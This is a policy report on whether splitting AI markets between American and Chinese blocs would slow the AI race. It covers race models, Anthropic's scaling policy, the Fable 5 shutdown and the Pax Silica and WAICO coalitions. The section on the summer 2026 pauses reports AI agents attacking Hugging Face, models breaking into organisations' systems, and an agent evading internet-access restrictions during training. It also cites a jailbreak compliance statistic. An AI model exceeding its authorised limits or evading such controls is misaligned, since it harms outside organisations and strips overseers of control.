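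Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners on safety helps most when a small advantage settles the race. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer. States that can see each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they find they are close. In one of the paper's simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer until decisiveness reaches about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. The 2013 finding that openness tends to be dangerous therefore holds mainly for highly decisive races.

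Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example of each danger from the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959, so the United States built quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The other example is the launch of Sputnik, which showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower had not made the American satellite programme a priority, but after the launch he sped it up. A partition that hid each bloc's best models would make mistakes like the missile estimate more likely and shocks like Sputnik less likely.

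It is hard to say which of these matters more for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and most frontier models presumably fit that description better than the atomic bomb did when scientists were still guessing about it. Some secrecy might therefore help in an uncoordinated race, but it would hurt any attempt to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and revealing it, and find that a longer delay makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

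Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's systems are dangerous too, both states take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This could matter when access is divided, because a protected home market may keep a weaker and less careful developer in business.

### Access in return for restraint

In the models described so far, the laggard gains nothing by staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard stops racing for the most powerful kind. The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power, much of it through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

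In their model, research produces discoveries at random, and at some unknown point a discovery leads to a transformative AI that benefits the state that has it and harms the other. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both. Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap constant. While the bargain holds, the leader is sure to get transformative AI first, and the laggard gets technology without paying for research. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

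The bargain works only for some gaps between leader and laggard. When everyday uses of AI bring modest benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind either accepts the deal or gives up without one. When those benefits are larger and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, both sides cooperate if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it prefers to race because it might win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it no longer worries about losing.

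Paying a laggard to stay out of the race doesn't work as a substitute for sharing knowledge with it. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to return to the race. Hosted access looks more like the payments. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a government order can end it at any time without notice. A state that has only rented a model is also not much better able to build one afterwards. If a producer state wanted other countries to stay out of the race, an offer of weights or training would therefore be more believable than an offer of hosted access.

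An order that simply shuts a country out offers it nothing in return for restraint. In the cases this model covers, such an order works only if the country is too far behind to race, no matter what it is offered.

### How much of the hurry comes from competition

Dividing markets can reduce only the part of the hurry that comes from competing for them. Labs also hurry because each bears only some of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two causes. In its model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable during a takeoff period, which runs from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common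 rule set to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to about 4 per cent.

Removing the contest and leaving everything else in place closes over 90 per cent of the gap between those two probabilities. The share falls to 69 per cent if full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead. It is also smaller if one corrects for the shared danger first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the gap in the high-risk case and 44 per cent in the low-risk case. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not an estimate. The result follows partly from Gan's decision to set the strength of the contest so that racing labs put half their computing power into research.

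Even so, it suggests the most that partition might achieve. An actual partition would achieve less, because American labs would still compete with one another for American customers, and Chinese labs for Chinese ones. Each lab would also still bear only part of the danger from its own speed, because a loss of control in one bloc would affect the other too. Gan also finds that if one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less, so if competition eased in one bloc and its labs slowed down, that bloc could not count on the other to slow down as much.

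In Gan's model, complete openness does better than division. If every lab published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each lab would bear all the danger that its research added, so all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Actual open releases come late and leave out much of the research, but the result shows that giving everyone access can remove competition for a lead, as can keeping rivals apart.

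### An illustration with two prizes

None of these models includes both a commercial prize that states can divide and a strategic prize that they can't. The following example includes both. It is original to this report and uses round numbers for illustration.

Economists often model a race as a lottery contest, in which a rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the prize is worth V, a rival that spends x out of a total of X has an expected payoff of Vx/X − x. Each rival spends until one more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by one unit, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. With n equal rivals, X = nx, so each spends V(n − 1)/n² and the total is V(n − 1)/n. Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and four spend three quarters.

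Suppose two American and two Chinese labs compete for a world market worth 100. They spend 75 in total, or 18.75 each. The two states also compete for a strategic prize that each values at 100, and they spend 50 in total. If the market is split into two protected halves worth 50 each, with two labs in each half, each pair of labs spends 25, so market spending falls from 75 to 50. Spending on the strategic contest stays at 50 unless excluded states join it.

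| Situation | Market spending | Strategic spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world market | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| Divided market, no new racer | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Divided market, one excluded state joins | 50 | 67 | 117 |
| Divided market, two excluded states join | 50 | 75 | 125 |

Two new racers are enough to cancel the gain. The labs would still like the partition, because each lab's expected profit doubles from 6.25 to 12.5.

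The saving from partition shrinks as the number of labs grows. Splitting a market worth M equally between two blocs with n labs in total saves M/n. If M is 100, the saving is 25 with four labs but only 10 with ten, because more competition remains inside each bloc. If k excluded states join a strategic contest worth S, they add Sk/(2k + 4) to the spending. Partition therefore lowers total spending when M/n is larger than Sk/(2k + 4). With one new racer, M has to be more than two thirds of S if there are four labs, and more than one and two thirds times S if there are ten. Partition is therefore more likely to lower spending when there are few labs, the market is large relative to the strategic prize, and few excluded states are able to join the contest.

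If swing states stay open to both sides, the saving also shrinks in proportion to their share of the market. If they make up half the market, the four labs in the first example save 12.5 instead of 25.

### Where the illustration could mislead

Less spending doesn't necessarily mean less risk, because labs that compete less might cut spending on safety as well as on speed, and only a cut in speed would help in the way the example suggests. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is still almost 54 per cent when every racing lab puts 25 per cent of its computing power into safety, up from 5 per cent. Slowing down to the coordinated pace reduces that probability far more. The formula also leaves out rivals' attitudes to risk, which can affect how much they spend in a lottery contest, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes.

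Assuming that all racers are equal exaggerates the danger from excluded states. If two states already spend a total of 50 on a prize of 100, a newcomer's first unit of effort brings it an expected 2 units of the prize. If that unit costs it 2 or more, because it has fewer chips and engineers, it does better to stay out. At a cost of 1.5 it joins on a small scale, and total strategic spending rises to about 61, compared with 67 if it were an equal racer. Because there is so little computing power outside the United States and China, most excluded states would probably face costs far above 2. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) claims that its main result for two racers holds with more racers, including smaller states, but this does not show whether such states would choose to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also fix in advance which states race, and they observe that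 most states have never had a nuclear weapons programme. The threat of new racers is most serious where several states could pool their resources, or where a state wants its own AI for reasons other than winning.

Partition reduces total spending less when some labs have higher costs than others. Suppose the two Chinese labs have to pay twice as much as the American ones for the same progress. By the reasoning above, they would stay out of an open world market, and the American labs would spend 50 on it. Under partition, the Chinese labs would spend 25 in their own market and the American labs would cut their spending to 25, so the total would stay at 50. Partition would slow the leaders but bring two weaker labs into the race behind them. This is an extreme case, since Chinese models already sell well abroad, but even if the Chinese labs' costs were only 50% higher, the saving from partition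 would be 16, compared with 25 when costs are equal.

The size of the prize for winning the race is uncertain, and dividing access might change it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models it as a variable, W. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so it has little to gain from a dangerous race when W is small. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite writers who think the first country to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and others who think espionage would soon wipe out any advantage. They also judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

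If that is right, the two states value the strategic prize differently. Suppose the United States values it at 100 and China at 50. Together they spend only 33. If being shut out of American models convinced China that the prize was worth 100, total spending would rise to 50, which would erase about two thirds of the saving from the divided market without any new country joining. If both states came to value the prize at 150, the whole saving would be gone.

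The last difficulty is that the example counts spending on the market and on the strategic prize separately, though a lab's research can serve both. Suppose this research counts in full towards the country's strength, each state values the strategic prize at 150, and governments pay only for what their labs don't provide. Each state then wants national spending of 37.5. Before the partition, the labs in each country spend that much for commercial reasons, and governments pay nothing. After it, the labs in each country spend 25 and the government adds 12.5. Total spending across the two countries is still 75, but governments now provide a third of it.

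## Whether protected markets or a longer lead make developers slow down

Many people who want to keep China behind in AI argue that a longer American lead would also make AI safer. In their view, excluding a rival protects revenue and, if the exclusion covers chips or models, keeps the rival further behind. A developer with a longer lead could then delay a model without losing its position, and would spend the delay on safety. The main weakness of this argument is that the leading American developers' closest rivals are each other, and excluding other countries does not change the competition between them.

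### The case for a lead, and its critics

In 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an early version of this strategy, an "entente" of democracies that would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published the month before the shutdown of Fable 5, argues that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments may avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also expects a large lead to give the United States more influence over AI safety in China.

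Anthropic supports this with evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In a US government test that used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. If these results are typical, they are a reason to prefer that American developers stay in front, but they don't show that those developers would slow down with a longer lead.

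Anthropic also describes the competition as an ongoing contest with no finish line, which makes it hard to see when anyone would use a lead to slow down. A developer that uses six months of a one-year lead for testing has six months left. The more valuable the lead is for other purposes, the more the developer loses by delaying. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, for example, predicts that countries with a lead in advanced AI would have far larger economies than the rest within a decade and would not need "godlike advances" to gain a decisive military advantage. A government that believes this has a strong reason to keep every month of its lead. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that in September 2026 President Trump opposed calls for a slowdown while saying that the United States was already ahead of China.

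Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, rejected the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars*. He thinks that if the United States and China race to build artificial general intelligence, both will lose to the machines, so it matters little which country is ahead. On this view, each government already has a selfish reason not to build AI it can't control, whether or not it has a lead. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of them are often wrong. This makes it hard to use a lead as a safety margin. A developer that believes it is a year ahead might plan nine months of testing, only to find that its rival needed four months to catch up. A developer that knows its estimate could be that far off may not risk the delay.

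Companies have also argued against restraint by pointing to competition with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Some people who make this argument surely believe it. But a company that wants to avoid regulation can make it whether the American lead is three months or three years, so a longer lead wouldn't necessarily make regulation easier to pass.

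Amodei's more recent version, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), deals with some of these objections. He argues that developers should slow down because AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of capable ones. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

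According to Kumari, Amodei accepts that American companies can't safely slow down by more than their lead over China. He wants controls on chips and remote computing and protection against the theft of model weights, and believes these measures could widen that lead over the next three to five years. A wider lead would let companies safely slow down further, but he relies on outside evaluators working inside each company, and on agreements between companies in democratic countries, to bring about the slowdown.

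### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Anthropic's own rules link pausing to its lead over competitors. Until February 2026, its policy on catastrophic risks committed it to reduce the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors.

The commitment for a company in the lead applies only if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The commitment does not define a significant lead in months.

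"Highly capable" is a much higher standard than being the best model on the market. In February, Anthropic's working definition was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Since April, Anthropic has also stated in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but this does not commit it to pausing.

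The condition covers competitors of any nationality. If every Chinese developer were two years behind but OpenAI were about to finish a highly capable model, Anthropic would have no obligation to delay under this commitment. Partition could trigger that obligation only if Anthropic were also well ahead of every American rival.

Partition might help more with another of the policy's commitments. Anthropic commits to matching its competitors' precautions, and to delaying its own models until it does, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk. If exclusion kept Chinese developers far from that level of capability, Anthropic would need this evidence only from American companies, and independent evaluators could help provide it. But if Chinese developers stayed close, partition would probably make their precautions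 harder to check.

Anthropic says it changed its policy because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused alone, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new condition creates a similar incentive, since a company that doesn't want to delay can conclude that its rivals are close. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its judgement.

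The old commitment may have been weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, including when other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if others didn't.

### The closest rivals are American

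Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top place changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. All the record-setting models that Epoch lists came from American companies. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are far enough ahead that other companies will struggle to catch them.

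Three months of extra testing is almost twice as long as that median stay in first place. A company that delayed its models by three months while its rivals kept their usual pace would therefore often lose its place to another American company before it released anything. It wouldn't necessarily lose every customer, because switching takes effort and small differences in scores may not matter to most users. Still, such quick turnover suggests that lengthening the lead over China from, say, seven months to eighteen would do little to reduce what a company loses by delaying.

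In the example from the beginning of the report, three months of extra testing cost a company $500 million in expected losses to rivals. Suppose that four fifths of the customers it lost would go to other American developers and one fifth to Chinese ones. A complete partition would reduce the expected loss by $100 million, to $400 million. If Chinese models remained available in the United States, and half of the customers the company could lose to Chinese developers were abroad, partition would reduce the loss by only $50 million.

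A partition of foreign markets can therefore protect at most the foreign share of a developer's revenue, and it would protect less than that, because Chinese rivals would otherwise take only part of it. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the United States accounted for about a fifth of the use of its Claude app. This is a poor guide to revenue, since it counts free and paid use alike and leaves out businesses that connect through a programming interface. Even so, it suggests that an order that excludes all foreigners could cost an American developer a lot of business.

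Chinese developers also compete more on price than on being first. Kumari cites data from the measurement platform Larridin, in which several Chinese models could handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracked for around a fifth of what American models cost. American models kept an advantage on the hardest tasks. A customer who chooses a Chinese model for its price probably won't switch back because an American company releases its next model a month earlier. Protecting American companies from Chinese rivals would then reduce the pressure to cut prices more than the pressure to hurry. It would still reduce the pressure to hurry somewhat, since a company that charges five times as much has to stay well ahead to justify its price.

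The best example of a developer using its lead for safety is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Mythos Preview from the general public. Anthropic's paper *2028* reports that, while only selected partners had the model, Firefox's developers used it to fix more of the web browser's security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The public got Fable 5, a newer model, about two months later. The case fits the argument that a developer in the lead can wait without falling behind. But Anthropic delayed only the public release and kept developing better models. It also chose to delay without any government order protecting it from foreign rivals.

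A lead can also make everyone else go faster. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that a leading company has more power to improve safety practices across the industry, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. That is his judgement of his own company, but if it is right, Anthropic sometimes slows down for reasons largely unrelated to market protection.

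### What happened when Fable 5 was offline

The shutdown of June 2026 removed Fable 5, one of the most capable models, from the market for almost three weeks. For the first week after its return, Anthropic capped its use at half the normal weekly limits, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. If less competition makes developers slow down, other companies should have felt less need to hurry during those weeks.

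OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, went ahead with GPT-5.6, though only for vetted partners at first, as the government had asked. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who described American labs as on a "very rapid treadmill" of overtaking one another. He considered the government's intervention one of the most important changes in AI in four years. The intervention delayed GPT-5.6, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had planned to take longer because Fable 5 was gone.

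The shutdown of Fable 5 may even have given competitors more reason to hurry. A rival's absence reduces the danger of losing customers to it, but also creates an unusual chance to win over its own. The Next Web points out that a frozen model meant paying customers going elsewhere. A company with a model ready had a good reason to release it before Fable 5 came back, and nobody knew when that would be. A permanent division of markets would not create the same opportunity, because the excluded company's customers would need to find a new supplier only once.

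David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that restricting access to the best American models abandoned the strategy of winning a global race through innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote. Axios adds that American developers could face government limits on how fast they move while Chinese developers do not. It also reports that Chinese systems matched the best American models in cybersecurity in two security evaluations. If those evaluations were right, the restrictions were delaying American companies in an area where they no longer had a lead. Chinese models were also gaining users on OpenRouter in those weeks, but Axios links this to customers trying to save money, so the shutdown may not have caused it.

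Sacks's objection is strongest if delaying a release also delays the development of the next model. A company can lose some revenue for three weeks and continue its research, so the immediate effect on the American lead was probably small. Repeated or unpredictable delays could do more damage by making investors less willing to fund new data centres. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish" for investors.

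Several news outlets suggested that officials lifted the controls partly because they feared foreign rivals would catch up. The Next Web stresses that this was the outlets' own analysis and the government gave no such explanation. If the outlets were right, the episode supports one part of Anthropic's case for a lead, since a government that feared China less might have kept the controls longer.

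This one episode can't show how a lasting partition would affect developers. The shutdown hit American customers as well as foreign ones, so it didn't divide markets by country. It lasted less than three weeks, while companies plan and train models over many months, and GPT-5.6 must have been close to completion before the shutdown began. OpenAI also had reason to fear an order like the one Anthropic received, which would have made it more cautious even if competition had no effect. Nobody can know when OpenAI would have released GPT-5.6 if Fable 5 had stayed online.

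A division that lasted a year or more would provide better evidence. Researchers could then compare how long developers tested their models before and after it began, and check whether those most exposed to foreign competition changed their behaviour most. They would also need to separate legally required delays from voluntary ones, because a rule that forces a company to wait 30 days slows it down whether or not it feels less competitive pressure.

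### Why developers paused in the summer

From July to September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. The timing suggests they were reacting to dangerous behaviour by their own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during faulty security tests. A month later, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

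On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced that it was pausing all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

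Reduced competition is a poor explanation for these decisions. The June controls had ended before the first pause, so Anthropic's best public model was competing with OpenAI's again, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. In his September essay, Amodei says he was convinced to call for a slowdown by two things unrelated to protected markets: the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face.

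A comfortable lead over China may still have made the pauses easier to accept. Alberto argues that Amodei's proposal need not endanger Western dominance because China is too far behind. Even if an incident prompted a company to pause in a particular week, its lead could explain why its managers thought they could do so without being overtaken. But OpenAI paused without a comparable lead over Anthropic. Fear of a serious accident, or of its legal and political consequences, can evidently outweigh fear of an American competitor for at least a few weeks.

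OpenAI and Anthropic also found that they could influence each other directly. When Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said they supported Amodei's proposal. These statements fall far short of an agreement on speed, but they gave Anthropic some assurance about its closest rival, which a barrier against Chinese models could not have done.

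### If American developers slowed down together

A lead over China would matter more if the American developers could agree among themselves to slow down. They would no longer have to worry about each other, and the size of the lead would determine how long they could wait before a Chinese developer overtook them. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

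ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that slowing down would shrink the American lead less than many people expect. Chinese developers, about seven months behind on most estimates, make much of their progress by following American ones. They distil American models, buy training materials that have become cheaper, and copy methods that have already worked. If American companies held back every new model for another six months while they continued to develop better ones, Chinese companies would be learning from material six months older, so the real gap might stay about the same. A release delay gives a company more time to prevent misuse by the public, but it does less to prevent accidents inside the company, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which began during an internal evaluation.

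Limits on computing power would slow development itself. ChinaTalk expects them to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each step took ten times as much as the one before, for example, a developer that gave up half of its computing power would fall only about 0.3 of a step short of where it would otherwise have been. ChinaTalk adds that any revenue American companies lost as a result would not necessarily go to Chinese companies.

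Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, bases a similar conclusion on the American advantage in computing power, which he puts at nine to one. He argues that as AI systems do more of the research, this advantage increasingly translates into faster progress. He considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If five American developers shared the nine units equally and China put its one unit into a single project, each American developer would have less than twice as much computing power as the Chinese project.

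Others doubt that a lead of this size is long enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, has also estimated how much time Amodei's more specific proposals would gain. Amodei suggests a law that would stop developers from using a much more capable new model to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. If this began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, the group's median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay systems able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

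Anthropic's own first steps are smaller. It has agreed to try a 14-day waiting period, which Lifland expects would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. Anthropic also delayed a large training run by six weeks while continuing other research. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. These delays are small compared with an existing lead over China of about seven months. Anthropic may be keeping some of that lead in reserve, but it seems more likely that competition at home and what it would lose by waiting currently keep its delays short. If so, another year's lead over China would not by itself make Anthropic wait much longer.

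Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. Amodei also wants to seek coordination with China, but he would keep the export controls in place throughout. China may not agree to coordinate while the controls remain. Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and shut China out of global AI governance.

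## How the American and Chinese blocs compete for other states

China had already founded an international organisation on AI governance, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), when Global Times complained that Amodei's proposal would shut China out of AI governance. WAICO and the American-led coalition Pax Silica both signed up dozens of states in 2026. Dividing access to AI therefore creates a second contest, alongside the one between developers, in which each producer state tries to win over uncommitted countries.

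### What Pax Silica asks and offers

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories of the group's founding declaration by August. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the European Union among the members.

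Ten members, including India, Singapore and the Emirates, signed a further text in San Francisco on 15 November. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces it. The signatories agree that sensitive technologies, including software and know-how, and critical infrastructure, such as ports and data networks, need protection. They call this protection "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The text gives no member a right to chips or models; it comes closest when it recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies".

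Thirty-five countries have signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which ITIF says focuses on expanding access to AI and building AI infrastructure. The signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Joining Pax Silica has not guaranteed access to American models or chips, which seems to depend more on a country's own dealings with Washington. The EU joined on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), while Fable 5 was still closed to every European. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that a week later, after Washington had lifted the controls, the Commission was still hoping to negotiate access to Mythos. Singapore was a founding member, but the American remote-access rule of November still requires licences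 for advanced chips going there. By contrast, the United States relaxed its chip controls for the Emirates in July after their support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

### What WAICO asks and offers

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation on AI and its governance "for the benefit of all humanity". A council of members makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members by August, among them Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Vietnam, Iran, Brazil,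 South Africa and Kenya. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country signed at the founding. None is on SESEC's list either.

By November there were 38 founding members, and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to a foreign ministry spokesman cited in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree approving the agreement and may have confused the two.

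WAICO plans to train people in developing countries, connect those who need AI systems with suppliers, encourage joint open-source projects and support the UN's work on AI. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) reports that developing countries were offered 5,000 training places at the conference where Xi Jinping announced WAICO's creation. None of this is a promise of computing power or of any particular model. An Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to both at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, so members evidently still have to press for it.

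SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards. They could adopt them without any formal obligation. If Chinese engineers train a ministry's staff on Chinese models, for example, the ministry will probably find it easiest to base its rules for buying AI on what those models can do.

### Why each side wants swing states

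Swing states can offer customers, minerals and electricity to a producer state, and can support its technical standards. Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap power for data centres, and Indonesia has nickel and copper. The Philippines has offered Pax Silica a 4,000-acre industrial site, and its Board of Investments expects to sign a framework agreement by the end of 2026, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Critics say the site will displace farming and fishing communities.

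Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Business Standard that Beijing has to court other countries to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a powerful network of allies. He thinks this gives "swing countries" bargaining power. These countries have more than two possible suppliers. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) says that India and the Gulf states are also expanding what they offer to developing countries.

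In principle, this contest gives each side a reason to offer better models sooner, especially if a country has to choose one bloc. Suppose a swing state spends $1 billion a year on AI. If it buys from both blocs, American developers might win an extra tenth of its spending for three months, or $25 million, by releasing a better model three months early. If it instead has to commit to one bloc for five years, and the early release raises the chance that it picks the American one from 50 to 55 per cent, the expected gain is 5 per cent of $5 billion, or $250 million. Once the country has chosen, neither side gains much by hurrying until the commitment runs out.

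That $250 million belongs to the whole bloc. If four American developers expected to share the country's business equally, one of them would gain only about $62 million from releasing a model early. The governments have more to gain, because they also want the minerals and the support for their standards. They can compete with loans, chip licences and investment deals, none of which requires a new model.

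### Whether a country may belong to both

In late October, Business Standard reported the State Department's position that a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica if it is also "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a rival vision of super intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI in general). A commentary in Caixin Global says Washington had already given signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement a similar warning, reportedly telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The commentary also says the administration assured Singapore in May that membership would not oblige it to choose between the United States and China, then told it to choose in an August letter.

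China publicly takes the opposite position. It has invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az, and its ambassador in Washington has invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. China has less to lose from openness, because a country that belongs to both groups might otherwise not have joined China's at all.

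The State Department has not said publicly what "substantively" means. Signing a treaty as a founding member seems to qualify. It is less clear whether sending an observer or buying a Chinese model without joining anything would qualify. According to the commentary in Caixin Global, Singapore could not enforce a ban on Chinese models anyway, because businesses have already downloaded the open ones.

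Kazakhstan is the clearest test of whether a state can join both blocs. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and three weeks later signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. It is the only country on both The National's list of Pax Silica members and SESEC's list of WAICO members. Both sides have kept investing there. In 2026 the Kazakh government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chipmaker Nvidia, for what it calls a data centre valley. Local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion. These figures can't be used to compare the size of the American and Chinese offers, because the first is a ceiling for a single project and the second is money invested in one year.

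Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Business Standard that Kazakhstan benefits from both sides but is in a "very precarious spot". The data centre project gives Washington leverage because the chips need American approval. Kazakhstan also has some protection, because expelling it would put at risk the minerals and power that made it attractive. It was still in both groups in late October. It did not sign the San Francisco text, but neither did most other members, so its absence is weak evidence of how Washington now regards it.

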